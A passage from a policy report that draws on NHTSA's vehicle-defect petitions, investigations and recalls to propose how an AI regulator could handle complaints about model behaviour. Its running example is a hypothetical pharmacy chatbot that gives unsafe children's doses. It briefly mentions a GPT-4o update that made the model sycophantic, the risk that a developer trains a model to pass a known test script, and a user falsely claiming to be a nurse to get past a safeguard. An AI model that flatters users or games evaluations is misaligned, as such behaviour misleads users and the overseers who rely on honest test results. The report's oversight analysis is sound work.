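| Ford 7.3-litre engines | 13 June | 23 October | 132 | None |

Staff may have read some of these petitions before opening the files. The deadline for the Ford petition had passed by then. The petitioner alleges that engines can fail at motorway speed with little warning, and that Ford knew the cause and released a software patch without telling owners.

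The Robotaxi petition moved fastest, despite its thin evidence. One possible reason is that media attention or driver-assistance technology can make a subject a priority, as ODI officials had told the inspector general. A fleet of driverless taxis near schools may justify moving quickly, but a petitioner reporting a danger that attracts less attention should not have to wait four months for a file number. An AI regulator could list every petition publicly within a few days of receiving it and show the decision date beside it.

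### From petition to recall

A late grant can be a small part of the total delay. NHTSA took more than nine months to grant the Center for Auto Safety's petition about Jeep fires, about five months past the deadline. The recall came in June 2013, some 43 months after the petition. If NHTSA had met the deadline and everything else had taken just as long, the recall would still have come in about January 2013.

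Claims Journal quotes the Center's director, Clarence Ditlow, as saying in 2014 that at least 31 people had died in fiery rear crashes since the petition, or roughly one every two months. NHTSA's investigation found 51 fire deaths, but some came before the delay, so they can't all be blamed on it. An earlier recall also wouldn't have saved everyone, because the trailer hitches helped only in low-speed crashes.

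The Center petitioned NHTSA about fires in Hyundais and Kias on 11 June 2018 and added the Kia Soul in July. ODI opened a file on 21 August, asked both companies for information in September and October, and granted the petition on 29 March 2019, 291 days after the petition was sent. A month before the grant, the Center for Auto Safety (2019) complained to Congress that NHTSA had still taken no formal action to reassure drivers.

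While ODI was studying the petition, Hyundai and Kia began six recalls covering nearly 740,000 vehicles, including some that were not in the petition. Two of the recalls have 2018 numbers, so they came within seven months of the Center's letter. The petition may not be the only reason for the recalls, because ODI was already investigating engine failures in most of the same models (NHTSA, 2019).

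ODI also learned how widespread the fires were. When the Center for Auto Safety welcomed the grant, it said the petition had started with 120 fires and a handful of injuries. ODI's final record lists 3,125 fires, 103 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had reported 2,721 of the fires, or 87 per cent. The record mentions removing duplicates only from the count of deaths, so the true number of fires may be somewhat lower, but it was certainly many times the number the petitioner could have known about.

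After the petition was granted, the Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened a preliminary evaluation of Kia and another of Hyundai. The Center for Auto Safety warned that a long investigation would not protect owners, who needed recalls and repairs that worked. It wanted all of the vehicles, almost 3 million, recalled. In May 2021 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.3 billion settlement, according to the Center's *Kia and Hyundai Non-Crash Fires*.

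These two cases suggest that the questions ODI asks while reviewing a petition can matter as much as the decision to grant it. The Hyundai and Kia petition was 171 days overdue when NHTSA granted it, but the companies had already recalled hundreds of thousands of cars. An AI regulator would want the power to question developers from the day a petition arrives, without having to open a full investigation first.

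### Why ODI is slow, and what might speed it up

ODI's leaders told the inspector general that heavy correspondence and slow approvals caused delays, and that thorough work takes longer. The last point is surely true, but some of the delays had nothing to do with thoroughness. In April 2021 a manufacturer asked for more time to supply information due in June. ODI's leaders agreed that month but didn't tell the investigator, so he or she didn't draft the paperwork until October. Another investigation had been open for more than three years because ODI and the manufacturer were still discussing how to resolve it.

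NHTSA's main defence is that it doesn't wait for a case to close before it acts. Insurance Journal quotes the agency's then deputy head, Sophie Shulman, saying this in response to the audit. NHTSA also keeps some investigations open after a recall to check that the repair works. A long investigation may therefore be a sign of careful supervision, and the average number of days open overstates how long drivers went unprotected.

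The Hyundai and Kia recalls support this defence, but the Jeep recall does not. The defence also does not excuse a late decision on a petition, because until the petition is decided, the petitioner has neither an investigation nor a published reason to challenge.

Joan Claybrook, who once ran NHTSA, thinks complex petitions may need more than 120 days. According to Claims Journal, she wants Congress to extend the deadlines and then cut the agency's budget or its head's salary when the agency misses them.

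Longer deadlines for hard cases make sense, provided the regulator has to explain what makes a case hard. Cutting a slow office's budget would probably make it slower. Cutting the pay of an official who can change the office's priorities would be better targeted, but the official could avoid the penalty most quickly by denying every petition just before the 120-day deadline. The law on chemicals takes a better approach by making a missed deadline grounds for a lawsuit. For AI, an overdue petition could go automatically to the independent reviewer, who would set a final date and publish the regulator's reason for the delay.

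The auditors pointed out that NHTSA had not revisited its timeline targets since 2011 and asked whether they were realistic. NHTSA replied that it had since revised them, but it did not give the new figures. It added that standard timelines don't suit every investigation. An AI regulator should publish its targets so that petitioners can tell whether a case is late.

### Models that change every few months

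OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow within days. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 75 days after the launch, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

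If someone had petitioned about GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched, a regulator with NHTSA's deadline would have had until 1 January 2027 to decide, and the model's successor would have been on sale for 45 of those days. At the 339-day average of the audit's earlier sample, the decision would have come in August 2027. If OpenAI kept releasing a model every 75 days, it would have released four models after Astra by then, and eight by the end of a preliminary evaluation of average length, 617 days.

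One gap between two models is a weak basis for a forecast, and developers sometimes slow a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra to test the model's ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. A regulator would also have to follow the whole model family, because OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

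A model can change even before its release. Early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained that the models got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers. Keverenge reports that OpenAI thought some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. A developer could likewise tell a petitioner that their tests missed later improvements, which is another reason to record the time of every test.

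Developers can also correct a model far faster than a carmaker can repair a car. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update in less than a week, so a petition would have been useless for getting it withdrawn.

But sycophancy on that scale was easy to notice, because users encountered it in everyday conversations and posted the results. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in one in 22 conversations might never cause the same outcry, since most parents who got a bad answer wouldn't know it was bad. Petitions are most useful for problems like this, which developers face no public pressure to fix.

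Delay also does more harm when a product has many users. If parents asked the pharmacy's chatbot about children's medicine 1,000 times a day, it would give 45 dangerous answers daily at the petitioner's measured rate of 4.5%. That adds up to 5,400 during a 120-day review and more than 15,000 in 339 days. Even at 2.4%, the bottom of the petitioner's range, it would give 2,880 in 120 days. Many parents would check the dose or notice the mistake, but nobody should have to rely on that for four months.

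### A quick first answer

An AI regulator could tell each petitioner within ten working days whether the petition is valid, whether officials have reproduced the behaviour, how urgent the case seems and when to expect a decision. NHTSA can rarely test a claim that quickly, because it may have to find a wrecked car or write to the manufacturer. But an official with a laptop could run the pharmacy petitioner's 200 questions in a day or two.

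This seems manageable while there are few petitions. If each first answer took as long as a brief review in the earlier staffing estimate, 50 petitions a year would occupy two or three people. At 500 a year, the regulator would have to combine similar petitions or answer the less urgent ones more slowly.

Under a tight deadline, staff might reject any petition about a failure they couldn't reproduce quickly. Petitions about rare failures that outsiders struggle to find would be most at risk, so the regulator's first answer should never be a denial based on the evidence. If ten working days of tests found nothing, the regulator could say so and use the rest of its time to ask the developer for records. Sixty days might then be enough for a simple petition, and 120 for one that needed the developer's data.

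### Interim measures

The most urgent interim measure is to preserve the evidence. A car named in a petition will usually still exist in a year, but a developer may delete an old version of a model or the records of how people used it. The regulator could order the developer to keep a working copy of that version, with its settings and any relevant logs, from the day the petition arrived. Logs of private conversations would need protection, so the developer could hold them under seal until the regulator granted the petition. The order would require some storage and have almost no effect on the developer's reputation.

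A warning to users is more intrusive, and restricting the product is even more intrusive. The pharmacy could have its chatbot stop answering questions about children's doses and give a pharmacist's phone number instead. That would prevent the dangerous answers, but a parent who asked at three in the morning might get no help and guess the dose. The regulator would have to compare the harm from bad answers with the harm from no answers, and might find it better to let the chatbot quote the printed label word for word.

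Developers would reasonably object to any restriction based on an untested claim, especially one from a rival or a short seller. Before restricting a product, the regulator should therefore reproduce the behaviour itself and give the developer a few days to reply, unless a delay of days could lead to deaths. The restriction could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons, so that a product would not stay restricted just because the regulator was slow.

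### Petitions that carry over to the next model

Lakafossis's petition covered Teslas up to the 2023 model year. By the time NHTSA denied it in March 2026, three more model years had begun. The delay mattered little because the agency found no defect and the principle of one-pedal driving had not changed. Such delays would matter constantly with AI models, because a developer could escape any petition by releasing a new version before the deadline.

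The simplest solution is for a petition to carry over to the successor model unless the developer shows that the behaviour has gone. The developer is best placed to show this because it can test both versions in bulk. Suppose it runs the petitioner's script on the new model and gets no dangerous doses in 200 conversations. If the old rate of 4.5% still applied and the conversations were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10,000, so the new model is almost certainly better on that script.

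The new model could still give dangerous answers after 200 clean conversations. When a test finds no failures in n trials, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Here that is 1.5%, or 15 dangerous answers a day at the pharmacy. To show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean trials. The regulator should also write some of the questions itself and keep them secret, because a developer that had seen the petitioner's script could train the new model to pass it.

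Carrying petitions over to successor models indefinitely could be unfair. A successor may be a substantially different product, and a developer should not have to answer for one old transcript every time it releases a model. The duty could end once a successor passes a test the regulator accepts, or after a year if nobody has seen the behaviour again. The regulator would still have to decide what to do about the old version, which business customers may keep using long after the developer has moved its own website to the new one.

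## Investigating and correcting behaviour produced by software

A regulator must establish that an old model had a dangerous behaviour before it can know whether a new model has lost it. ODI has faced much the same difficulty since the 1970s with cars that allegedly surged forward on their own. Drivers insisted they had been pressing the brake, but mechanics could find nothing wrong with the cars.

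### Surges with no broken part

ODI's first investigation of sudden acceleration covered about 60 million General Motors cars and lasted eight years. As NHTSA later recounted, ODI closed it in 1986 after concluding that many of the drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Nine in ten of the cars that crashed had no cruise control, then the only electronic device that could have opened the throttle.

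Some models still attracted far more reports than others. The Audi 5000 had 586 reports for every 100,000 cars. In 1987 the head of NHTSA ordered an independent study. Engineers from a Department of Transportation research centre examined ten models and interviewed drivers, and outside experts, including an engineering professor and a psychologist, reviewed the data.

NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000) explains the study's reasoning. A mechanical fault should leave evidence. An intermittent electronic fault might leave none, but engineers should be able to reproduce it in a car or on a test bench. The engineers concluded in 1989 that if there was no sign of a sticking throttle or faulty cruise control, the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal. This argument by elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete.

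In July 1999 Sandy McMath, a lawyer in Arkansas, petitioned NHTSA to reopen the study, arguing that an electrical fault could bypass the cruise control's logic and make a stationary car accelerate. He also said that NHTSA had ignored Ford's data on 2,800 incidents and that cars had no true failsafe. McMath represented the parents of two boys who were injured, one fatally, when a 1988 Lincoln allegedly surged in 1995.

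ODI analysed Ford's data, took apart a cruise control valve, and interviewed mechanics who had worked on the Lincoln. In December 1999 its staff inspected the crash site and drove the car. They found nothing to support McMath's theory, and NHTSA denied the petition in April 2000. The denial looks sound on the evidence ODI had. But the test drive took place four and a half years after the crash, and driving an old car once could hardly rule out an intermittent fault.

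A demonstration can mislead too. In 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi whose accelerator pedal went to the floor by itself. A consultant for people suing Audi had drilled a hole in the transmission and injected compressed air, which opened the throttle. NHTSA never found a production car built that way. A demonstration in which a petitioner got dangerous doses from the pharmacy's chatbot by rewriting its hidden instructions would mislead in the same way, because parents use the chatbot with those instructions intact.

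### The Toyota petitions and the recalls

Between 2003 and 2009, ODI evaluated five petitions about unintended acceleration in Toyotas with electronic throttles. All five dealt at least partly with surges at low speed. ODI also carried out three investigations. One, PE04-021, began in the same year as the second petition, DP04-003, so NHTSA may have granted that petition.

NHTSA credits these eight inquiries together with prompting four recalls, for floor mats that trapped the accelerator, pedals that stuck and pedals that caught on something. It does not give the outcome of each petition or say whether ODI narrowed any of them, so it is unclear how much credit the petitioners deserve for the recalls.

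The faults behind the recalls were mechanical and appeared mostly at higher speeds. Mats trapped the pedal after drivers had pushed it to the floor, typically to overtake or join a motorway. Other pedals stuck because of too much friction, which could develop after a cool, humid night. Some people cited a 2007 Toyota Avalon as proof of an electronic fault until engineers removed its pedal and made it stick in a test.

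A fatal crash in August 2009, which investigators blamed on a floor mat, led to intense publicity about Toyota's electronics. Complaints about speed control in Corollas rose by 12,800 per cent between the first quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010. The danger is very unlikely to have risen that much in a year, so a regulator that ranks hazards by complaints needs to allow for the effect of news coverage.

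NHTSA then studied the throttles with NASA. By NHTSA's account, they concluded in 2011 that the low-speed surges most likely came from drivers pressing the wrong pedal rather than from Toyota's electronics or software. A review for the National Academy of Sciences found that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigations of the electronics. It added that looking for causes other than pedal error was "not likely to be useful" unless someone could explain why the brakes had also failed.

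NHTSA took part in the first of these reviews and was the subject of the second, so its summary of them deserves some caution. The agency may have turned to NASA because it lacked the software expertise, or because it needed a partner the public would believe. An AI regulator would probably need outside experts for both reasons, at least in its early years.

NHTSA seems to have been right to reject the electronic theory for the low-speed surges. People who blamed the software when pedals were trapped or sticking were wrong about the cause but right that some Toyotas could speed out of control. A regulator should therefore investigate the behaviour a petition describes, even if the petitioner's explanation is clearly mistaken.

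### One Corolla, examined four ways

Robert Ruginis petitioned NHTSA in September 2014 about Corollas from model years 2006 to 2010, after his wife's car hit a parked vehicle as she pulled in behind it. She said she had braked and the car had sped up. ODI's review of his petition, DP14-003, is the fullest example of how the office tests such a claim.

ODI began with the car's event recorder, which stores a few seconds of data from before a crash. The data seemed to support the petition, because at impact the brake was on and the accelerator was at idle, yet the car's speed and engine revolutions had doubled in less than two seconds. But the recorder took readings only about once a second, and the brake had been off in all the earlier ones. Tests confirmed that a quick press of the accelerator could fall between two readings and produce the same data. The recording therefore clearly showed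 late braking, but the mistaken press of the accelerator had to be inferred.

ODI also acquired the car and drove it for more than 2,000 miles at a test centre in Ohio without seeing a surge. This is fairly weak evidence, because a 2,000-mile test would have an 82% chance of missing a surge that happened once every 10,000 miles on average. The brake tests were more persuasive because they didn't depend on catching a rare event. Even at full throttle, the brakes could hold the car still with less than 20 pounds of force on the pedal, so normal braking should have stopped the car regardless of what had opened the throttle.

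Next, ODI examined the 163 complaints that Ruginis had found in its database. After removing duplicates and adding his wife's crash, it had 158 cases.

| What ODI concluded | Cases | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The driver pressed the wrong pedal or braked too late | 105 | 93 |
| The driver pressed both pedals at once | 28 | 2 |
| The complaint concerned something else | 25 | 10 |

Recordings existed for 17 of the crashes. In 15 of these, the drivers had alleged that their cars accelerated after they braked. The recorders showed no braking in 12 of the 17 crashes, braking only at the moment of impact in four, and late braking in one. This is strong evidence that honest drivers can be wrong about what their feet did. People who report a chatbot's answer from memory may also be wrong, so a petition should include the transcript.

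Finally, ODI considered the software. Ruginis relied on Michael Barr, an expert witness in lawsuits against Toyota who had examined the source code of a 2005 Camry. Barr theorized that a task running on the throttle's computer could stop, leaving the throttle stuck at its last setting. When engineers deliberately stopped that task, a technique called fault injection, the throttle did not open further, and pressing the brake cut the power.

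ODI also knew from the experiment that if the task had been failing on the road, drivers would have complained of accelerators that did nothing and engines that lost power during braking. ODI found no such pattern in complaints or warranty claims. The Corolla's throttle computer also came from a different supplier and ran different code.

Barr and others replied that nobody could be expected to reproduce the failure, because "the test space is effectively infinite". ODI objected that this made the theory impossible to evaluate scientifically. ODI was probably right about the Corolla, where the theory didn't match what drivers had reported. But for a language model the number of possible conversations is effectively infinite, and a regulator that insisted on reproducing every failure would miss the rare ones.

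Fault injection would work well for chatbots. Suppose officials suspect that the pharmacy's chatbot sometimes reads pounds as kilograms. They could force it to make that mistake in a test, see that the doses come out 2.2 times too high, and then search the company's logs for doses wrong by that factor. This would reveal failures in real use even if nobody managed to trigger one on demand.

NHTSA denied the petition in May 2015, and the denial looks sound. The agency agreed with Ruginis that surges in car parks are dangerous, but did not agree that Corollas were at fault. Police in North Carolina recorded 2,411 crashes between 2004 and 2008 in which drivers admitted to pressing the wrong pedal. ODI received fewer than 40 complaints from the same state and period about crashes after sudden acceleration, counting all makes of car.

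### When a user's mistake is a design defect

If so many people press the wrong pedal, the design of the controls may be part of the problem. Most manufacturers accepted a version of this view in the late 1980s, when they fitted a lock that prevents a driver from shifting out of "Park" without pressing the brake. Investigators blamed the drivers, but the lock still helped. Early studies found that complaints of sudden acceleration fell, particularly for surges just after the driver had shifted out of Park.

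NHTSA has since accepted that a foreseeable mistake can point to a defect. In a guidance bulletin on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) said a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't guard against errors that drivers can be expected to make. One example was an unusual electronic gear lever that gives no feel of which gear the driver has chosen, so some drivers will get out believing the car is in Park. Another was a driving system that lets people hand over control but doesn't allow for their being distracted when they have to take it back.

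The bulletin also covers defects in software more generally. NHTSA considers software, including later updates, to be vehicle equipment, so it can order a recall even if no safety standard applies. Investigators don't have to find the cause if a product fails a significant number of times in ordinary use, and that number need not be a large share of the total. If they know the cause, they can establish a defect before anything has failed. The bulletin doesn't have the force of law, but much of it is based on court rulings from the 1970s about wheels, carburettors and other mechanical parts.

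These principles would suit AI well. ODI criticised Barr for not identifying a specific software fault, which may seem inconsistent with them, but ODI had other grounds for rejecting his theory. The Corollas' record consisted largely of crashes that driver error could explain.

Costas Lakafossis's petition about Teslas, DP23-001, tested how far NHTSA would go in blaming a design for its users' mistakes. Many electric cars slow down when the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator, so people can drive for long periods without touching the brake. Lakafossis argued that this encourages them to press the wrong pedal in an emergency. According to NHTSA's *Shift Interlock Request* (2023), he wanted Tesla to add a lock requiring drivers to press the brake before shifting from Drive to Reverse. He also proposed making drivers take their foot off the pedals periodically.

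NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026 for three main reasons: one-pedal driving is common in electric cars, the few relevant collisions involved cars that had responded correctly to their drivers' inputs, and there was no evidence that the proposed lock would have prevented those collisions. The first reason is weak, because a whole industry can adopt a bad design. The second doesn't really answer Lakafossis, who was complaining about cars that act on a driver's mistake. The third is much better, because the earlier lock on Park did nothing to prevent mistakes made later in a journey, and a new one might not either. Comparing pedal-error crashes per mile in one-pedal cars and other cars would have been more useful than any of these arguments.

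NHTSA was more willing to blame the design of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 after concluding that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA said the weak controls could lead to "foreseeable driver disengagement" and avoidable crashes. People may stop watching the road when a system does most of the driving, and the manufacturer can help prevent this.

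The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose a parent tells the pharmacy's chatbot that a child weighs 40, without giving a unit. The parent means pounds, but the chatbot calculates the dose for kilograms, and the child gets more than twice the right amount. Although the parent made a mistake, this is surely a design defect, because plenty of tired parents would make the same mistake, the consequences could be serious, and the chatbot could prevent them by asking for the unit. Small print telling parents to check with a doctor would not fix the defect, because many of them won't read it.

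Deliberate misuse is harder to judge, but NHTSA's bulletin covers "predictable abuse" as well as honest mistakes. A customer might falsely claim to be a nurse to get information about controlled drugs. If a single unsupported sentence gets past the safeguard, and the answer could hurt someone else, the pharmacy should have to explain why it has no stronger one. It would be unreasonable to call the chatbot defective if the customer needed weeks of expert work to get the answer.

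### The Waymo school buses

The most useful precedent for correcting AI behaviour began without a petition. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American law generally requires drivers to wait while a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop sign.

| Date | What happened | What prompted it |
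|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 | A media report of one incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updated the software in all affected cars | Waymo's own analysis of a rise in such incidents |
| 24 November 2025 | ODI asked whether Waymo would file a recall | A letter to Waymo from the school district in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo filed the recall | Its Safety Board's decision on 2 December |
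| 6 November 2026 | ODI opened a recall query, RQ26006 | Incidents after the update |

In the Atlanta case, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident. ODI reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. An investigator could apply the same reasoning to a popular chatbot.

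Waymo found the cause quickly. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to stop them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software classed them as blocking it. Two sensible features had combined to produce dangerous behaviour, although no part had broken. Language models may well fail in the same way when a change meant to improve one ability alters another.

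Waymo's engineers had identified the problem in October, and the company chose not to wait for its next regular release. By the time it filed the recall, all 3,067 affected cars had the new software. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

As head of ODI, Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix". A recall is useful even if the cars already have the new software, because it creates a public record of the defect, its cause and the promised remedy, and ODI can later check whether the remedy worked. An AI developer that quietly changed its model would leave no such record. The law should require developers to file a notice when they correct a serious behavioural defect, even if they correct it before anyone asks.

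Early signs suggested that the update might not be enough. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. The Robot Report says five happened after Waymo had told the district it had issued software updates. Those five don't prove that the final update failed, because Waymo may have given the assurance before every car had the new software.

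Almost a year later, ODI opened the recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents ODI had identified came after November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

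Neither fact settles the matter. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the query came about 51 weeks after that. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, three-quarters would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had almost halved. ODI has not published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Citations are a poor measure too, because police don't see every violation, and the first case that Waymo traced to the faulty release did not lead to a citation.

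### Access to versions, logs and tests

ODI could investigate Waymo properly because it could make the company answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, contains 12 sets of questions. ODI asked for the software version in use at every incident, video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation, and an explanation of why the car had acted as it did. It also asked for all relevant tests, including unfinished ones, every related design change since March 2020, and any change planned for the next 120 days. Refusing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

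ODI can use this power before it grants a petition. In May 2023, while still reviewing Lakafossis's petition, NHTSA (2023) gave Tesla 30 days to hand over complaints, lawsuits, crash recordings, vehicle logs and its own studies of one-pedal driving. Tesla could ask for confidential treatment of business secrets but still had to supply them.

A request about the pharmacy's chatbot could follow the Waymo letter closely. The regulator would ask for the model version and hidden instructions in use on each date, the full conversations in which a dangerous dose appeared, earlier test results and any planned update. Asking for an explanation of each answer might achieve less, because a developer often can't tell why a language model produced one number rather than another. Waymo's engineers, by contrast, can display the path a car planned and the movements it predicted.

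The regulator would also need to run the models itself. If it had the version before the suspect one, it could put the petitioner's 200 questions to both. Suppose the older version gave one dangerous dose and the newer one gave nine. If both were equally dangerous and the conversations were independent, a gap at least that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Officials would have good reason to ask what the developer had changed. The regulator would need staff who can write test scripts, handle statistics and recognise a dangerous dose, so a pharmacist might be as useful as another programmer.

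### Deciding when a behaviour is fixed

The Waymo case also shows why the definition of the defect matters. Waymo defined it as a fault in software issued from 20 August until the release of 5 November, so by that definition the defect was gone once every car had the update. In its information request, ODI asked about any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. A car that did so in 2026 for a new reason would fall outside Waymo's definition but would be just as dangerous to a child crossing the road.

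An AI regulator should define defects by behaviour, as ODI did. The developer of the pharmacy's chatbot might correct the confusion between pounds and kilograms and announce that it had fixed the fault. The defect would remain, though, if the chatbot still recommended adult doses for children when parents mentioned a child's age but not the weight.

The regulator should also judge a fix against a maximum failure rate. ODI asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let ODI calculate violations per encounter. For the chatbot, the regulator might require fewer than one dangerous dose in 1,000 questions about children's medicine. It should set this limit before seeing the developer's results, since both sides will otherwise be tempted to call whatever the developer has achieved a success.

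The test should also check whether the correction causes new harm. Waymo's feature was meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses, and a car that became too reluctant to move could block a bus or an ambulance. A chatbot that refused every question about children would pass a test that counted only dangerous doses. The regulator could therefore include ordinary questions that the old version answered correctly, and require the new version to answer nearly all of them just as well.

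### Choosing a remedy

A software update is only one of the possible remedies, and it is often not the quickest.

| Remedy | Vehicle example | What the pharmacy could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Waymo kept its cars off freeways | Send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist | People lose a service they may need |
| Go back to an earlier version | None in the cases described here | Restore the previous model | Its old faults return too |
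| Update the software | Waymo's school-bus update | Install a corrected model or change its instructions | May remove only one of several causes |
| Guard against user error | The lock on "Park" | Ask for the unit before giving any dose | Some users will still answer wrongly |
| Warn people | Recall letters to car owners | Put a notice on the website | Many past users will never see it |

Several of these can work together. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones, and kept the restriction while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways nine days later (Waymo, 2026). In November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the cars are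 staying off freeways until there is a final fix. The two recalls may have different causes, but the second is a reminder to keep a restriction until the updated product has passed the test.

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it could update every car without writing to any owners. Many AI developers would share this advantage, because a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can update it without contacting users.

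But an update can't correct an answer that someone has already received. A parent may have written the wrong dose on the medicine bottle and still be following it months later. The pharmacy should contact the people affected where it can. If they used the chatbot without logging in, as the petitioner did, a prominent notice on the website may be the best it can do. The notice should give the dates and the kinds of question affected, so that parents can tell whether to check the answer they were given.

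### Checking again after the fix

ODI opened the Waymo query 354 days after the company finished updating its cars. It moved faster on Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) shows that ODI was questioning Tesla about the remedy less than five months after Tesla filed the recall. Even five months would be slow for a chatbot whose model changes every few months.

A regulator could instead schedule the checks when it accepts the remedy. It might rerun the test after 30 days and again with every significant release for a year. The developer would report any new failures in its logs, along with the number of relevant conversations, so that officials could calculate a rate. Testing each release matters because the school-bus problem appeared after Waymo changed another part of the software. A later update could also bring back an old behaviour, and the people making it might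 not know it had ever been a problem.

These checks would cost much less than a fresh investigation, because the regulator would already have the questions, the marking rules and the agreed limit. If a parent or researcher later found that dangerous doses had returned, they could send in the new transcripts and ask the regulator to reopen the case without proving the original defect again.

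## When nobody petitions: the GM ignition switch

A regulator can reopen a case based on new transcripts only if somebody sends them in. For more than ten years, some General Motors cars could shut off on the road without warning, and nobody petitioned NHTSA about it, as the Associated Press reported in Claims Journal. The GM case shows how a regulator can overlook a deadly defect when its staff screen complaints badly and the manufacturer hides what it knows. It can't show that NHTSA wrongly denied a petition, because nobody filed one.

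### How the switch failed

The key in the ignition turned too easily. A driver's knee, a heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the switch from "run" to "accessory" or "off". The engine then stopped while the car was still moving, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The air bags lost power too, so they might not deploy in a crash.

GM knew early on that the switch was weak. According to Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that held a hearing on the recall in April 2014, the supplier told GM in February 2002 that the switch fell short of GM's minimum specification, and GM approved it anyway (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015). GM's engineers proposed solutions in 2005, but the company decided that none of them made "an acceptable business case". DeGette put the extra cost at 57 cents.

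GM sent its dealers a bulletin telling them to warn customers against heavy key chains. The company left out the word "stall" because it might suggest a serious safety problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), which summarises GM's internal investigation. In 2006 GM approved a redesigned switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so anyone comparing old and new cars by part number would have thought the switches were the same. GM says it didn't connect the switch with the air bags until December 2013.

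The recalls began on 7 February 2014 and eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. Early reports linked 13 deaths to the switch. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

### What happened to the warnings

The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general to find out what NHTSA had known. The resulting audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015), dates the first complaint to May 2003, when a driver reported that a Saturn Ion had stalled on a highway. Many later reports described the fault clearly, but GM and ODI's contractors filed them under different headings.

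| Report | Date | How GM or ODI's contractors classified it |
|---|---|---|
| An Ion's engine stopped three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | September 2003 | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
| A Cobalt stalled when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | March 2005 | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM's bulletin to dealers about keys turning by accident | February 2007 | Steering |
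| A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice turned off several times on the road | May 2007 | Electrical |
| A fatal Cobalt crash in which the air bags failed to deploy | June 2007 | No listed system involved |

Manufacturers had only 24 codes for vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 components, and ODI declined to advise them on which code to use. A search under any one code would have missed most of the reports. GM was not to blame for all of the confusion, because ODI's contractors made the error about the headlights.

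Between January 2003 and the first recall, ODI received 9,266 complaints about the affected models. Most of them probably had nothing to do with the switch. A member of Congress cited more than 260 complaints about cars that suddenly turned off while moving, about 3% of the total. David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, told the hearing that "human eyes" looked at every complaint.

From October 2010, a single employee read every complaint first and passed the worrying ones to eight screeners who were more specialised. In 2014 about 330 complaints arrived each working day, and the employee spent roughly half the day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that would leave about 44 seconds for each complaint. About 90% of complaints did not get past this first reader.

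ODI received 926 complaints about the GM cars between 2013, when it began requiring screeners to record their reasons, and the recall. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, compared with the usual 10%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had not deployed, but the specialised screeners dismissed those as showing no "actionable trend" or only a "minimal hazard".

Lack of training probably contributed. Three screeners who handled air bag complaints had no training in air bags, and one of them had been hired to review child seats. Four of the eight specialised screeners told the auditors they didn't consistently search for similar complaints, in some cases because it took too long.

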